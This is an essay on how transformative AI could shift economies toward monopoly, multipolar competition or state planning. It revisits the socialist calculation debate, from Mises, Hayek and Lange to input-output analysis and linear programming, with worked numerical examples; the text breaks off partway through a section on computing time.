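# Advanced AI and the balance between state control, monopoly and competing economic powers

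## Three ways an AI economy could be organised

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can do most or all human cognitive work, and so change how people and firms organise production. If it arrives, one firm could supply nearly all of it, many firms and countries could hold it and compete, or a government could direct its use and, with it, the use of most capital. Economists have argued about markets and planning since the 1920s. AI reopens the argument because part of the case against planning rests on the limits of what human planners can know and work out.

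Definitions of transformative AI vary in strictness. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, take the term from the philanthropy analyst Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. They also list other tests. One is growth in real output of 30 per cent a year or more, roughly ten times the industrial-age average. Another, from the investor Vinod Khosla, is AI that can do 80 per cent of the tasks in 80 per cent of jobs. They object that the tasks people do change over time, and that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 per cent of what people did in 1800. The later version of their agenda requires productivity growth of at least three to five times the historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025)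 has the strictest definition, requiring machines that, unaided, do every economically valuable task better than humans.

A definition based on growth is awkward here, because the speed of growth may itself depend on whether a monopolist, competing firms or the state controls the AI. A definition based on capability leaves that open. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use a capability definition, which is AI that can perform all the cognitive work humans can. They borrow the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe this as millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people in almost every field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

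As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents on long tasks, alone or in large teams, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that the transformative economic effects are still to come.

### Prices, plans and know-how

Every economy has more uses for steel than it has steel, and in a market, prices determine which uses get it. When builders of data centres want more steel, mills can charge more. A carmaker that sees the higher price makes a part from aluminium instead, or delays a new plant, without needing to know anything about data centres. The higher price also gives someone a reason to open another mill. But prices also ration goods by ability to pay, so a buyer with little money gets little steel, however urgent the need. This would matter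 much more if AI had taken away most people's wages.

Central planning is the allocation of resources by orders or targets from one authority, instead of by exchange at market prices. Its attraction is that a single authority can in principle coordinate decisions that affect each other, while separate managers may each ignore their effect on the others. For example, using more steel for shipyards leaves less for rails, fewer rails slow coal deliveries, and slower coal deliveries reduce steel output. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig begin their analysis from this advantage, but their slides on the same work also give two reasons for leaving decisions to people with local knowledge: some local information cannot be passed to the centre, and the centre can process only a limited amount of what it receives. Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist, made the first reason famous in 1945. His older colleague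 Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that without private owners trading machines and materials, a planner would have no prices to calculate with.

Some of the information that cannot be passed on is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot readily write down. A steelworker may judge from the colour and sound of a furnace that a batch is ready, without being able to say how. People often confuse tacit knowledge with knowledge that is scattered. A shopkeeper could write down how much peppermint ice cream is left and which customer always buys it, but head office went without these facts because collecting and reading such notes from every shop cost too much.

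Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the popular example of Walmart, the American retailer, whose machine-learning systems analyse detailed sales data at a centre in Bentonville, Arkansas, and can leave a distant executive better informed about stock and tastes than the shopkeeper. This is strong evidence about scattered facts, but much weaker evidence about skill like the steelworker's, which sales data do not record. For that kind of skill they rely on other cases, such as systems that learn from transcripts and eye-tracking of experts at work, or from the sensor records of self-driving fleets.

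Hitzig and Brynjolfsson's design rule is to keep knowledge in the same place as decision rights, meaning the authority to decide how an asset is used. Under this rule, if the steelworker's knowledge cannot be moved, decisions should be made at the furnace. But if AI can copy that knowledge to head office or a ministry, the rule no longer determines where decisions should be made, and the choice depends on other considerations.

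### Monopoly, many powers or a directing state

In an AI monopoly, one firm supplies most advanced AI, or the goods made with it, and has no effective rivals. Suppose a hospital needs an hour of compute, meaning processing power on the specialised chips that train and run AI models, to read a backlog of scans, and can buy it only from this firm. The firm compares the most the hospital would pay with what its own drug-design division could earn from the same hour. If the division could earn more, the hospital goes without. The firm still sells some hours, but no competitor pushes the price down towards cost, and the firm keeps many hours for its own use.

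A multipolar economy has several independent centres of economic power, which may be firms or states, and none can dictate to the rest. If one AI supplier refuses to serve a hospital, the hospital can try another, or rent chips and run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download. Similarly, a company building a data centre asks mills in South Korea, India and the United States for quotes on a tonne of steel beams, probably through an AI agent, while a shipyard bids for the same tonne. The beams go to the buyer who offers more, and a mill that charges too much loses the order to another.

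In a state-directed economy, the government decides the main uses of capital through ownership, orders, licences or credit, whether or not prices remain. In the severe version, a ministry assigns a tonne of steel beams to a particular power station on a set date, and a shipyard that also needs them has to wait. In a milder version, the mill sells the beams at a market price, but only a company with a building licence and a loan from the state bank can buy them. AI might do the calculations in both versions, but someone in government still has to choose whether to prioritise ships or power stations, and how much of one to give up for the other.

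Economists disagree about whether transformative AI will concentrate economic power or spread it. In a volume introduced by Agrawal and colleagues, Athey and Morton find that AI tends towards having few suppliers because it has high fixed costs, gains from having many users, and advantages for whoever holds the most data. In the same volume, Chatterji, Rock and Talamás argue that large corporations lose their advantage in attracting and keeping the best people once any start-up can use expert-level AI. Both could be right, with a few firms supplying AI while the industries that use it break up into smaller firms. Whether such an economy counted as multipolar would depend on how easily those smaller firms could change supplier.

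### Three questions that come apart

Talk of "capitalism or socialism" usually treats three questions as one: whether prices or orders determine how people use an asset, who owns the asset, and how many independent powers there are. These questions can be answered separately, although during the Cold War prices, private ownership and many firms seemed to go together, as did orders, state ownership and a single plan.

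Either prices or government orders can allocate what an industry produces, whether its owners are public or private. The Norwegian state owns about two thirds of the oil company Equinor, which sells its oil at world market prices. In 1943 the War Production Board, a United States government agency, divided the country's steel, copper and aluminium among military and civilian uses by quota, while the mills remained privately owned.

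Private firms also plan internally, as AI companies show. Fortune (2024) found that research teams at OpenAI drew their compute from a company budget that managers reassessed every quarter. OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, but half a dozen people familiar with the work said the team got far less. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that compute has been scarce inside the firm for years and that its allocation provokes "the most intense internal conversations". In these accounts, OpenAI allocates compute through budgets and argument, much as a government ministry allocates its resources.

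OpenAI plans inside a market, though. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that the company owned no significant amount of AI compute in 2024 and paid outside suppliers for what it used, including about $3 billion for training models and $1.8 billion for running them. So one company can own a chip while another decides what it computes. OpenAI's managers can also compare what a team would do with an hour of compute against what that hour costs. A firm that owned all the world's compute would have no such outside price. Mises raised a similar difficulty about socialist ministries, and private ownership of the one remaining firm does not remove it.

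The number of independent powers is also separate from who owns the economy and whether it uses markets. After the Soviet Union and China fell out in the 1960s, each ran a planned economy with state ownership, and neither could dictate to the other. A world of several such states is multipolar, even though none of them uses markets internally. Conversely, a thousand private companies could trade freely but all rent their AI from the same supplier, which would be the single power in that economy because it could cut off any of them.

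A finding about one of these questions does not settle the others. If AI made it possible to compute a good plan for a whole economy, that would bear on whether to coordinate it by prices or by orders. It would not be a reason for the state to own the steel mills or for the world to have only one planner. Similarly, a firm's success in capturing the market for AI does not make it good at deciding where steel should go.

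### Measuring concentration

The third question has a partial measure. Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, and the simplest gauge is the combined share of the largest four. The gauge is crude: four firms with a quarter of the market each score 100 per cent, and so does a market where one firm has 97 per cent and three others have 1 per cent each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index separates the two cases by squaring each firm's percentage share before adding, so that large firms count for more than in proportion to their size:

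HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

In a market with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the squared shares add up to 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 for the first market.

Under the United States government's 2023 Merger Guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and a merger in such a market is presumed harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points. The example market, at 3,000, is well above that threshold. If the firms with 20 and 10 per cent merged, their contributions of 400 and 100 would become 900, raising the index by 400 to 3,400. In February 2025, after the change of administration, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, kept the guidelines in force until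 the agencies revise them. The legal guide Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), updated in July, describes them as still shaping merger review.

The figure's reliability depends on how the market is defined. According to Chambers, a federal judge ruled in November 2025 that the commission had failed to prove that Meta, the owner of Facebook, holds a monopoly in social media. Much of the dispute was over whether TikTok and YouTube belong in the same market as Facebook. AI markets are even harder to define, because one company may sell chips, rented compute, models and finished products, with different rivals in each.

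The index also doesn't measure whether sellers are independent of one another. Four AI companies with the shares above would still score 3,000 if they all depended on one chipmaker or all took orders from one government. It seems right to treat the index as one of many indicators of AI's economic effects, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues do, alongside rates of company formation and bankruptcy.

### What could count as evidence

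Nobody has observed an economy run with transformative AI, so all the evidence is indirect, and the kinds differ in what they can establish.

Mathematical results are the most certain kind of evidence, but the narrowest in scope. A proof about how much computation a plan needs, or how many messages the mills and planner must exchange, holds for any human or machine planner that meets its assumptions, but it cannot show whether the mills report their capacity honestly. Economic models do include such motives, and can show the direction of an effect when their assumptions hold. However, much of the recent modelling assumes that the technology exists. Agrawal and colleagues asked their contributors to work out what follows if transformative AI exists, so the chapters are not evidence about whether or when it will.

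Historical evidence comes from real managers, workers and officials who lived under plans and under markets and had reasons to shade the truth. But the planners worked with paper or early computers, and planning usually came with dictatorship, war or poverty, so it takes care to work out which of these factors did the damage. Present-day tests are small enough to avoid that problem. Computers already help decide from minute to minute which power stations run, but a grid operator has one product and a fairly clear aim, and a whole economy has neither. Simulations and trials with AI-run markets allow proper comparisons, but they leave out most of what makes an economy hard to run.

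Figures on the AI industry describe the market shares of actual firms, but they go out of date within months. The conduct of governments is worth studying because it shows which powers over AI companies states already have and are willing to use. Any forecast of free competition or private monopoly needs to account for those powers, whichever outcome the economics favours.

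## The calculation debate: whether planners can do without markets

During the First World War, governments told factories what to make and set quotas for how much coal, grain and metal each user received. Lynne Kiesling recounts in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* that the Viennese economist Otto Neurath concluded that a government could also plan a complex economy in peacetime, and that money would become unnecessary. Neurath's planners would work in kind, using tonnes of coal, hours of labour and numbers of homes without converting these into a single total. They would compare whole plans by their effects on people's food, housing and health, much as a family choosing a home weighs a garden against a shorter journey to work.

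The war was weaker evidence for planning without markets than Neurath thought. A war ministry has one overriding aim, and its factories were still using methods that managers had chosen at pre-war prices. Mises, replying to Neurath in 1920, expected that a planned economy would keep going for a time because people remembered the market, and that its methods would then gradually stop making sense.

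### Capital goods that nobody trades

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) granted that planners could know which consumer goods people wanted most. In his example, citizens swap their rations, and if five cigarettes regularly trade for one cigar, officials can see how much people value each. But the state owns every mine, mill and machine, and nobody trades them, so no exchange rate forms between steel and labour.

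One of his test cases was a new railway. Suppose one route crosses a valley on bridges and takes 40,000 tonnes of steel and 1 million hours of labour, while another goes around it and takes 25,000 tonnes and 1.3 million hours. An engineer can supply all four figures and still not know which route is cheaper. The bridges use 15,000 more tonnes of steel but save 300,000 hours, so they are worth building only if a tonne of steel is worth less than 20 hours of work. With wages at $25 an hour, steel must cost less than $500 a tonne. The bridge route is $1.5 million cheaper if steel costs $400 a tonne and $1.5 million more expensive if it costs $600.

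Neurath could reply that planners should simply judge which railway the country would rather have. That might work for one railway, but it is much less plausible for the choice of alloy in a pump, because nobody can trace how that choice affects anyone's food or housing.

Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, reduce Mises's argument to three steps. Without private ownership of capital goods, there is no market for them. Without a market, there are no prices that reflect how scarce the goods are. Without such prices, nobody can tell which technically possible projects are worth doing. Economists call this the calculation problem.

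Mises considered ways that planners might calculate without markets. They might count labour hours, as Marxists proposed, but then two goods that each took ten hours in total would count as equal even if one used twice as much of a scarce ore. Alternatively, the state's coal enterprise might sell to its iron enterprise. Mises answered that no real price could form unless each enterprise owned its assets, and then the economy would no longer be socialist. He did not see state-owned firms in market economies as a counterexample, because they buy at market prices and copy private rivals. He did concede that an economy in which nothing ever changed could go on using its old prices.

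Everything therefore depends on whether a usable price has to come from a sale between owners.

### Lange's price-setting board

Twelve years before Mises's essay, the Italian economist Enrico Barone set out the equations a "ministry of production" would have to satisfy. For every good, the amount available must equal the amount people and factories want, and its accounting value must equal what it costs to make. These are also the conditions of a competitive market in balance. Bradley and Mosca (2014), in *Enrico Barone's 'Ministry of Production'*, credit him with showing that an efficient planned economy is possible in theory. But Barone did not think a ministry could solve the equations on paper. It would have to find the cheapest methods by trying them in real factories, and some of the trials would fail. His article appeared in English in 1935, along with Mises's essay, in the volume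 that opens with Hayek's *The Nature and History of the Problem* (1935).

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist then teaching in Michigan, thought planners could avoid having to solve the equations. Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* describes his "market socialism", in which the government owns the major industries and a central planning board sets prices. People still spend their wages in ordinary shops. Instead of seeking profit, managers must use the cheapest combination of inputs at the announced prices and produce up to the point where the last unit costs as much as it sells for. The board raises the price of a good that runs short and lowers the price of one that piles up. Abba Lerner also developed the idea, which economists often call the Lange-Lerner solution.

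Suppose the board starts with steel at $400 a tonne. At that price, factories want to buy 140,000 tonnes a month, and the mills, following the rule, make 80,000. The board adds $2 to the price for every thousand tonnes of shortage and waits for next month's figures.

| Month | Price per tonne | Factories want (tonnes) | Mills make (tonnes) | Shortage (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | 140,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 |
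| 2 | $520 | 128,000 | 104,000 | 24,000 |
| 3 | $568 | 123,200 | 113,600 | 9,600 |
| 4 | $587.20 | 121,280 | 117,440 | 3,840 |

The price converges on $600, at which the mills make the 120,000 tonnes that factories want. The board never has to ask why anyone wants steel. The economist Robert Heilbroner, quoted by Boettke and colleagues, recalled that in the 1930s this seemed to win the argument for planning, since the board only had to watch its warehouse stocks. The board would also find the right railway route this way. Planners would choose the steel bridges at the opening price of $400, but at $600 they would go round the valley. A price that no owners had bargained over would do what Mises thought only market prices could, although planners who committed in the first month would have built the wrong line.

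The board would need to know more than the table suggests, beginning with how far to move the price. In this example each extra dollar cuts demand by 100 tonnes and adds 200 to supply, so it closes 300 tonnes of the gap. If the board adds k dollars for every thousand tonnes of shortage, then:

next month's gap = this month's gap × (1 − 0.3k)

With k at 2, the gap shrinks each month to 40 per cent of its previous size. With k at 8, the price jumps to $880 and the mills make 84,000 tonnes too many. The board then cuts the price to $208, and the shortage reaches 117,600 tonnes, almost twice its original size. Any k above about 6.7 makes the swings grow like this. The board cannot work out that limit unless it knows how strongly mills and factories respond to price.

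Steel is also not a single good, since it varies by grade and location. A change in its price shifts demand for coal and aluminium, so their prices must change too. A turbine designed for one particular dam has no warehouse stock for planners to watch.

A harder problem is that the board cannot see costs. In the example, the cost of the last tonne rises by $5 with every thousand tonnes the mills make, so it is $400 at an output of 80,000 tonnes. Suppose the managers want an easier life and behave as if their costs were a quarter higher. The price then settles at about $692 and output at about 111,000 tonnes. Because supply equals demand, warehouse stocks look normal, and the board has no sign that the last tonne really cost only $554.

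Hayek pressed this point in 1940, according to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to a later edition of Mises's essay. The state would need a large staff of controllers to check the managers' calculations and then work out what the managers could have done instead. A private mill owner may also be idle, but a rival who can make steel for $554 gains by selling it below $692.

Kochanowicz also explains why Lange expected his scheme to improve on real markets. Incomes would be more equal because no one would receive income from capital, and long-term investment would not shift with passing changes of opinion.

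### Hayek's tin

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, grants what Barone had shown, that if one mind knew all the resources and all the wants, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic. But he thinks the equations leave out the main difficulty, which is that nobody ever has all those facts. Economists later called this the knowledge problem.

The facts Hayek had in mind are mostly ordinary ones, such as a machine that stands idle this week, a surplus stock that could cover an interrupted delivery, or a cargo ship leaving half empty. Someone on site knows each of these facts, but they may no longer be true when a report reaches the ministry. Statistics omit them because statisticians have to group together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that decisions must be left to the "man on the spot", who then needs some way of knowing what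 is happening elsewhere.

Prices supply this information. When data centres bid up the price of steel, the carmaker switches to aluminium. In Hayek's own example, the price of tin rises whether a new use has appeared or a source has disappeared, and users cut back. Some switch to substitutes, and the makers of those substitutes then economise too.

Lange's board would also raise the price of tin, but more slowly and with less detail than a market. A smelter with two buyers on the telephone can charge more that afternoon for a particular grade and delivery date, while a board works from periodic reports on a category called "tin". Langbert makes a related objection to Lange, that bureaucratic and political processes are too inflexible for trial and error. Computers improve both speed and detail, so this part of Hayek's case is more vulnerable to advances in technology than his admirers usually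 acknowledge.

Hayek describes competition as planning by many separate people and central planning as planning by one authority. He places monopoly between the two, with an organised industry doing the planning. An AI monopoly would therefore have some of the same trouble with local facts as a government ministry, and it would also have no outside price for its compute.

### Computation

Lange returned to the argument shortly before his death in 1965, in an article that appeared in 1967. He said that if he were rewriting his essay of the 1930s, he would put the equations on an electronic computer and have the answer "in less than a second" (quoted in Martinelli, *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*). He now saw the market as a slow computing device that predated electronics. But he accepted that some economic processes were too complex for any computer of the time,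 and he expected shops to go on selling consumer goods at market prices. He mainly wanted the computer for planning long-term investment, because today's prices are a poor guide to an economy that the investment itself will change.

In an August 2026 article, extracted in INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), the *Financial Times* commentator Martin Sandbu suggests that AI could make a socialist planned economy realistic for the first time, although he notes that nearly everyone expects it to bring a more intense capitalism. Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* quotes his claim, which goes further than Lange's, that AI might transcend price information altogether by predicting what people want and what it would cost to make. The legal scholar Feng Xiang, quoted in Robson and Tosi's *AI and Political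 Economy*, had already called AI the first real alternative to market signals.

AI most weakens the objection that planners could not solve the necessary equations in practice. According to Martinelli, the London economist Lionel Robbins accepted in 1934 that planners could solve the problem in theory but called the solution "quite unworkable" in practice. He was judging what clerks could calculate by hand. Faster machines do not remove every limit, because the mathematics of the problem determines how the work grows with the number of goods, but Robbins's version of the objection has lost most of its force.

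Kiesling replies that computing is not the same as calculating. She argues that a machine can process data, but what something costs depends on what people would give up for it, and only people's judgments can supply that. She seems right about where the inputs come from, but her contrast is too sharp. A computer that solves for a best plan also produces a shadow price for each scarce resource, which is the amount one more unit would improve the plan, and so measures what one gives up by using a unit. Shadow prices are only as good as the planner's information about wants and production methods, and most of the recent argument is about whether AI can get that information.

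### Dispersed and tacit knowledge

Many of the everyday facts Hayek cited, such as whether a machine is idle or a ship is half empty, are now easy to record automatically. The debate has moved to knowledge that people cannot put into words.

The Cosmos Institute's essay *AI won't fix central planning* (2026) describes a bank manager who meets a local business owner about extending a loan and senses that something is wrong. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved at earlier meetings, but she could not list these cues if asked. The essay considers the objection that Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, used driving as an example of it, and cars now drive themselves. It answers that driving is a narrow physical task, whereas the manager is interpreting another person's intentions.

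That may only describe what machines could do at the time of writing. One reader of the Cosmos Institute essay remarked that predictions that AI will excel at one thing but falter at another have fared badly over the past decade. The essay's deeper argument is that someone must decide what to record before a machine can learn from it, and may leave out the handshake. But a camera records the handshake whether or not anyone thought it important, and human managers overlook things too.

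*The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026), by the AI company Thinking Machines, makes the point in a way that depends less on AI's current limits. It argues that planners have always lacked knowledge rather than intelligence, because the knowledge used in production is tacit, local, short-lived and private to the people who acquired it at work. It contrasts this with chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed, all the relevant information is available, and AI advances rapidly without human help. Proving a famous theorem gives a system no information about which shipyard has a spare crane. Thinking Machines sells tools for customising AI models, so the conclusion that AI should be spread among many organisations suits its business, but the contrast still holds.

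The blog Streetwise Professor raises a problem that better sensors would not solve. Sandbu's AI is supposed to learn what people want from vast numbers of transactions, but those transactions would stop if the AI allocated everything. The objection is weaker if the planner lets people keep shopping, as both Mises and Lange assumed. It is serious for mines and machine tools, because the AI would have only old prices to learn from, and these would soon be out of date. Lange's managers would still generate new data by placing orders at the board's prices, but the data would be misleading if the managers were dishonest. Companies already struggle to get employees to reveal what they know, as the same blog points out, and design pay schemes to encourage it.

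### Knowledge that rivalry creates

Some of the facts a planner needs do not exist yet. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder, Akio Morita, overrode them, and the company launched the Walkman in 1979. The Cosmos Institute argues that more data about what people said they wanted would not have helped, because the wish for a Walkman came partly from seeing one. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026) makes the same argument about the iPhone, which consumers were not asking for in 2006.

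Other discoveries come from combining familiar things. The economist Israel Kirzner told of a mother who pays a salesman five dollars for a toy to soothe her baby, then sees that it is only marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have made from things in her kitchen for less than a dollar. Kirzner's lesson was that having facts is different from being alert to their use. But a machine can try out combinations of familiar things tirelessly, so AI might do well at this part of an entrepreneur's work.

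Martinelli argues that no advance in AI could let planners do without markets. He ranks agents by what they can do. A thermostat merely acts on its surroundings, a more capable agent chooses the means to a goal someone has set, and a "proactive" agent creates new goals. He argues that entrepreneurs are proactive and AI systems are not, so a planner who abolishes the market removes a kind of agent that AI cannot replace. The weak point is the distinction between goals and means. If someone tells an AI agent to run a profitable company and it decides to invent a new kind of music player, one could call the player a new goal or merely a means to profit. The same is true if a human founder invents the player to get rich.

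APG concedes that AI can run experiments, but asks who would decide which ones to fund and when to stop them. This seems the better objection. Sony is planned internally, and it nearly rejected the Walkman. If it had, another company could still have tried the idea. If a single body controls all the capital, nobody else can fund what it rejects, however intelligent it is. A planner could give separate budgets to rival teams and let them disagree, but that would recreate part of the market. The same objection applies to a private AI monopoly that keeps most of the world's compute for its own projects.

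AI could still reduce the trial and error that an economy needs. Another reader of the Cosmos Institute essay observed that large firms often already employ the people who later leave to found successful start-ups. If an AI inside the firm could judge those employees' ideas well, planning would replace some of the trial and error.

### Incentives and ownership

Mises thought a manager without property was dangerous even if honest, because he could share in the gains from a bold decision but bear only moral responsibility for the losses. The state must therefore restrict him with committees, which seldom innovate. Directors of private companies avoid this problem, he argued, because they usually own shares or hope to.

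His followers now rest their whole case on this point. Sandbu had written that an AI with data on every transaction would "surely bury Hayek". In a reply reprinted by the Property and Freedom Society (2026), the economist Saifedean Ammous objects that Hayek was the wrong target. He argues that however much data a computer has, it cannot calculate with capital that nobody owns, because nobody gains if the plan is right or loses if it is wrong. In his view, this is why Amazon can plan for hundreds of millions of people while socialism failed in a country as small as Estonia.

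Estonia is a poor example, since it was part of the Soviet Union at the time and took much of its plan from Moscow. The main claim is also too strong. Once steel has a price, the railway calculation gives the same result whoever owns the steel, and Lange's board can find a workable price for at least the standard goods. Private ownership adds somebody with a reason to notice that a price is wrong and to stop a project that is losing money. That matters a great deal, but it is a point about managers' motives, which AI might change. An AI system running a steel mill has no wish for an easier life. If it reliably did what the board told it to, the padded costs that raised the price to $692 would disappear.

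AI would not change the motives of the people who direct the planning board. Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, calls "AI socialism" only a superficial answer to Hayek and points to the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He writes that Stalin used what he knew to take as much grain as possible, and did not lack information or fail to compute the right allocation. With a better planning system, Stalin could have taken more.

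The Cosmos Institute adds that an entrepreneur who bets wrong loses his own capital, while a society that dismantles its price system cannot undo the change. It concludes that those who favour the change should have to prove their case. This is a persuasive argument against abolishing markets all at once, but not against letting an AI allocate one product in one region, with a market to return to if the trial goes badly.

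### AI agents that decide on the spot

If the AI optimists are right about tacit knowledge, an AI agent in a cannery could learn from long practice which line can switch from tin to aluminium, detect that one of the presses is free on Tuesday, and make the change within minutes when tin becomes scarce. It would do the job of Hayek's "man on the spot" better than any person. Hayek's account of local knowledge doesn't require the decision-maker to be human or the cannery to be private. In the passage about who should decide, he writes that we must solve the problem by "some form of decentralization".

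An AI agent still needs a signal that tin has become scarce elsewhere. Hayek held that even a single mind with all the facts would have to attach an index of value to each resource, because it could not rethink the whole plan at every small change. AI agents would therefore need something like prices. These could come from trade between owners, from a planning board like the one Lange proposed, or from a computer that calculates shadow prices. This part of Hayek's argument supports local decisions guided by a measure of scarcity, and a socialist economy could in principle have both.

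The case for markets in the full sense, with independent owners who trade, then has to rest on the objections about experiment and motive. If one ministry owns every agent, and all of them run copies of one model, they may all pass over the next Walkman for the same reason. They would also all serve the ministry's aims. Hayek wrote of using resources for ends whose importance only the individuals concerned know. An agent that works for a person has reason to pursue those ends, while one that works for the ministry may overrule them. In one of Martinelli's examples, a planner might know that Sarah needs a car to get to work, but not that the local mechanic is her uncle and would give her a discount. Sarah's own AI agent would know this, but she might not let the planner's agent know.

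An economy could be much more centralised than today's without being completely planned. A reader of the Cosmos Institute essay accepted that full planning was unlikely, but expected AI to make society less like an ant colony and more like a human body. Ants and cells both do most of their work locally, but information flow is far more centralised in a body than in a colony.

That could happen without a socialist government. APG describes a hypothetical AI monopolist that controls much of production and information and works closely with the state, and asks how different this would be from central planning. Acemoglu had already argued in Project Syndicate that Hayek's followers should worry about this, since a few large companies were leading AI development and much of humanity might get its information from the same model. He concluded that keeping an economy decentralised may now take more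 regulation, although readers of Hayek's essay have long used it to argue for less.

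## Mathematical results on computing and communicating a plan

How much arithmetic a plan takes depends on what the planners have already decided. In the easiest case, they know what households should receive and have chosen one way of making each product. They then only need to add up what the factories will use in production.

### Adding up a plan

The economist Wassily Leontief devised the standard method for this, which economists call input-output analysis. Suppose an economy makes only steel and power. Each unit of steel uses up 0.2 units of steel and 0.4 units of power, and each unit of power uses up 0.3 units of steel and 0.1 units of power. The planners want final users to receive 60 units of steel and 30 of power. Total output has to cover this final demand and everything the two industries consume:

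steel = 0.2 × steel + 0.3 × power + 60

power = 0.4 × steel + 0.1 × power + 30

The answer is 105 units of steel and 80 of power. The steel mills use 21 of the 105 units themselves and the power stations use 24, which leaves 60. For any number of products, Samothrakis (2020), in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, writes Leontief's relationship as

x = Ax + d

where x lists the total outputs, A is the table of inputs per unit and d is the final demand.

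Planners can also reach the answer by repeated correction. They start with targets of 60 units of steel and 30 of power, calculate that making those amounts would use 21 units of steel and 27 of power, and raise the targets to 81 and 57. The next round gives 93.3 and 68.1. The error roughly halves each round, and after ten rounds both targets are within 0.05 units of the answer.

Repeated correction takes little computation even for very large tables, because most products use few others directly. Bread, for example, takes flour and fuel but no ball bearings. Nearly every entry in the table is therefore zero, and a computer can skip the zeros. Cockshott and Cottrell (2007), in *Against Hayek*, estimated that the method takes k × N × M steps, where k is the number of rounds, N the number of products and M the average number of direct inputs. On a personal computer from 2004, their program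 balanced a table of a million products with 60 inputs each in 68 seconds. They estimated that a continental economy with 10 million products and 2,000 inputs each would take about an hour on a single processor.

Samothrakis drops the assumption that every unit of a good takes the same inputs, and has factories report how their needs change with the scale of production. He finds that planning 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods this way would be trivial on ordinary hardware.

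### Choosing a plan

An input-output table has only one recipe for each product, so a planner cannot use it to choose between steel and aluminium. It also does not limit the plan to the labour and ore the country has. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked on choices like these in the 1930s and developed what economists now call linear programming. In this method, the planner gives each product a value, lists the limits on resources, and looks for the plan with the highest total value.

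Suppose a mill has 40 hours of labour and 60 tonnes of steel. A batch of girders is worth 3 and takes one hour and 2 tonnes. A batch of pipes is worth 2 and takes one hour and one tonne. If the mill makes a batches of girders and b batches of pipes, the problem is:

maximise 3a + 2b

with a + b ≤ 40 (hours) and 2a + b ≤ 60 (tonnes)

If the mill makes only girders, it runs out of steel after 30 batches, worth 90 in total. If it makes only pipes, it runs out of labour after 40 batches, worth 80. The best plan is 20 batches of each, which uses up both resources and is worth 100.

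With one more hour of labour, the mill could make 19 batches of girders and 22 of pipes, worth 101. With one more tonne of steel instead, it could make 21 batches of girders and 19 of pipes, also worth 101. Each resource therefore has a shadow price of 1. At these prices, the inputs to a batch cost 3 for girders and 2 for pipes, which is what the batches are worth. This also proves the plan is the best possible, because all the resources together cost 100 and no product is worth more than its inputs.

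The mill can use the shadow prices to judge a new product without working out the whole plan again. A batch of rails that takes 3 hours and one tonne uses labour and steel worth 4 at these prices, so it is worth making only if its value is above 4. Nobody has traded steel or labour to get these prices, although Mises thought such comparisons required owners to trade them. The shadow prices hold only for moderate changes. Once the mill has 80 tonnes of steel, more is worth nothing, because it has no labour left to work it.

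The shadow prices also depend on the values the planner assigned to girders and pipes, 3 and 2. If pipes are worth 1 instead of 2, the best plan is 30 batches of girders and no pipes. Ten hours of labour go unused, so the shadow price of labour falls to zero, and that of steel rises to 1.5. A planner who misjudged how much people want pipes would therefore misjudge whether labour was scarce.

Kantorovich avoided choosing values by fixing the proportions of the final goods, such as three nappies for every towel, and maximising the number of sets. In his essay on Soviet planning, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), Shalizi objects that somebody still has to choose the proportions. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would have to fill in millions of details, which also involve choices about whose wants matter. A firm has an easier task because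 it can aim for profit. Shalizi still held this view in his notebook *Planned Economies* (2021, last updated April 2025), where he describes himself as a market socialist.

Cockshott and Cottrell, like Lange, would keep a market for consumer goods and infer what people want from their purchases. This seems adequate for goods such as towels, but it does not help with clean air or national defence, which people do not buy individually. Planners could limit pollution and treat the permitted amount as another scarce resource, but they would have to choose the limit themselves.

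In a follow-up essay, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi points out that if an economy could produce as much of everything as people wanted, all its shadow prices would fall to zero. People could take what they liked, and planners would only have to make sure that enough was produced. He thought such abundance would require either volunteers or automation "to the point of AI".

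### How the work grows with size

Shalizi's best-known argument is about computing time. In the best methods he knew of in 2012 that guarantee a speed, the number of steps grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 3.5. A problem with 1,000 times as many variables therefore takes 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, times as long.

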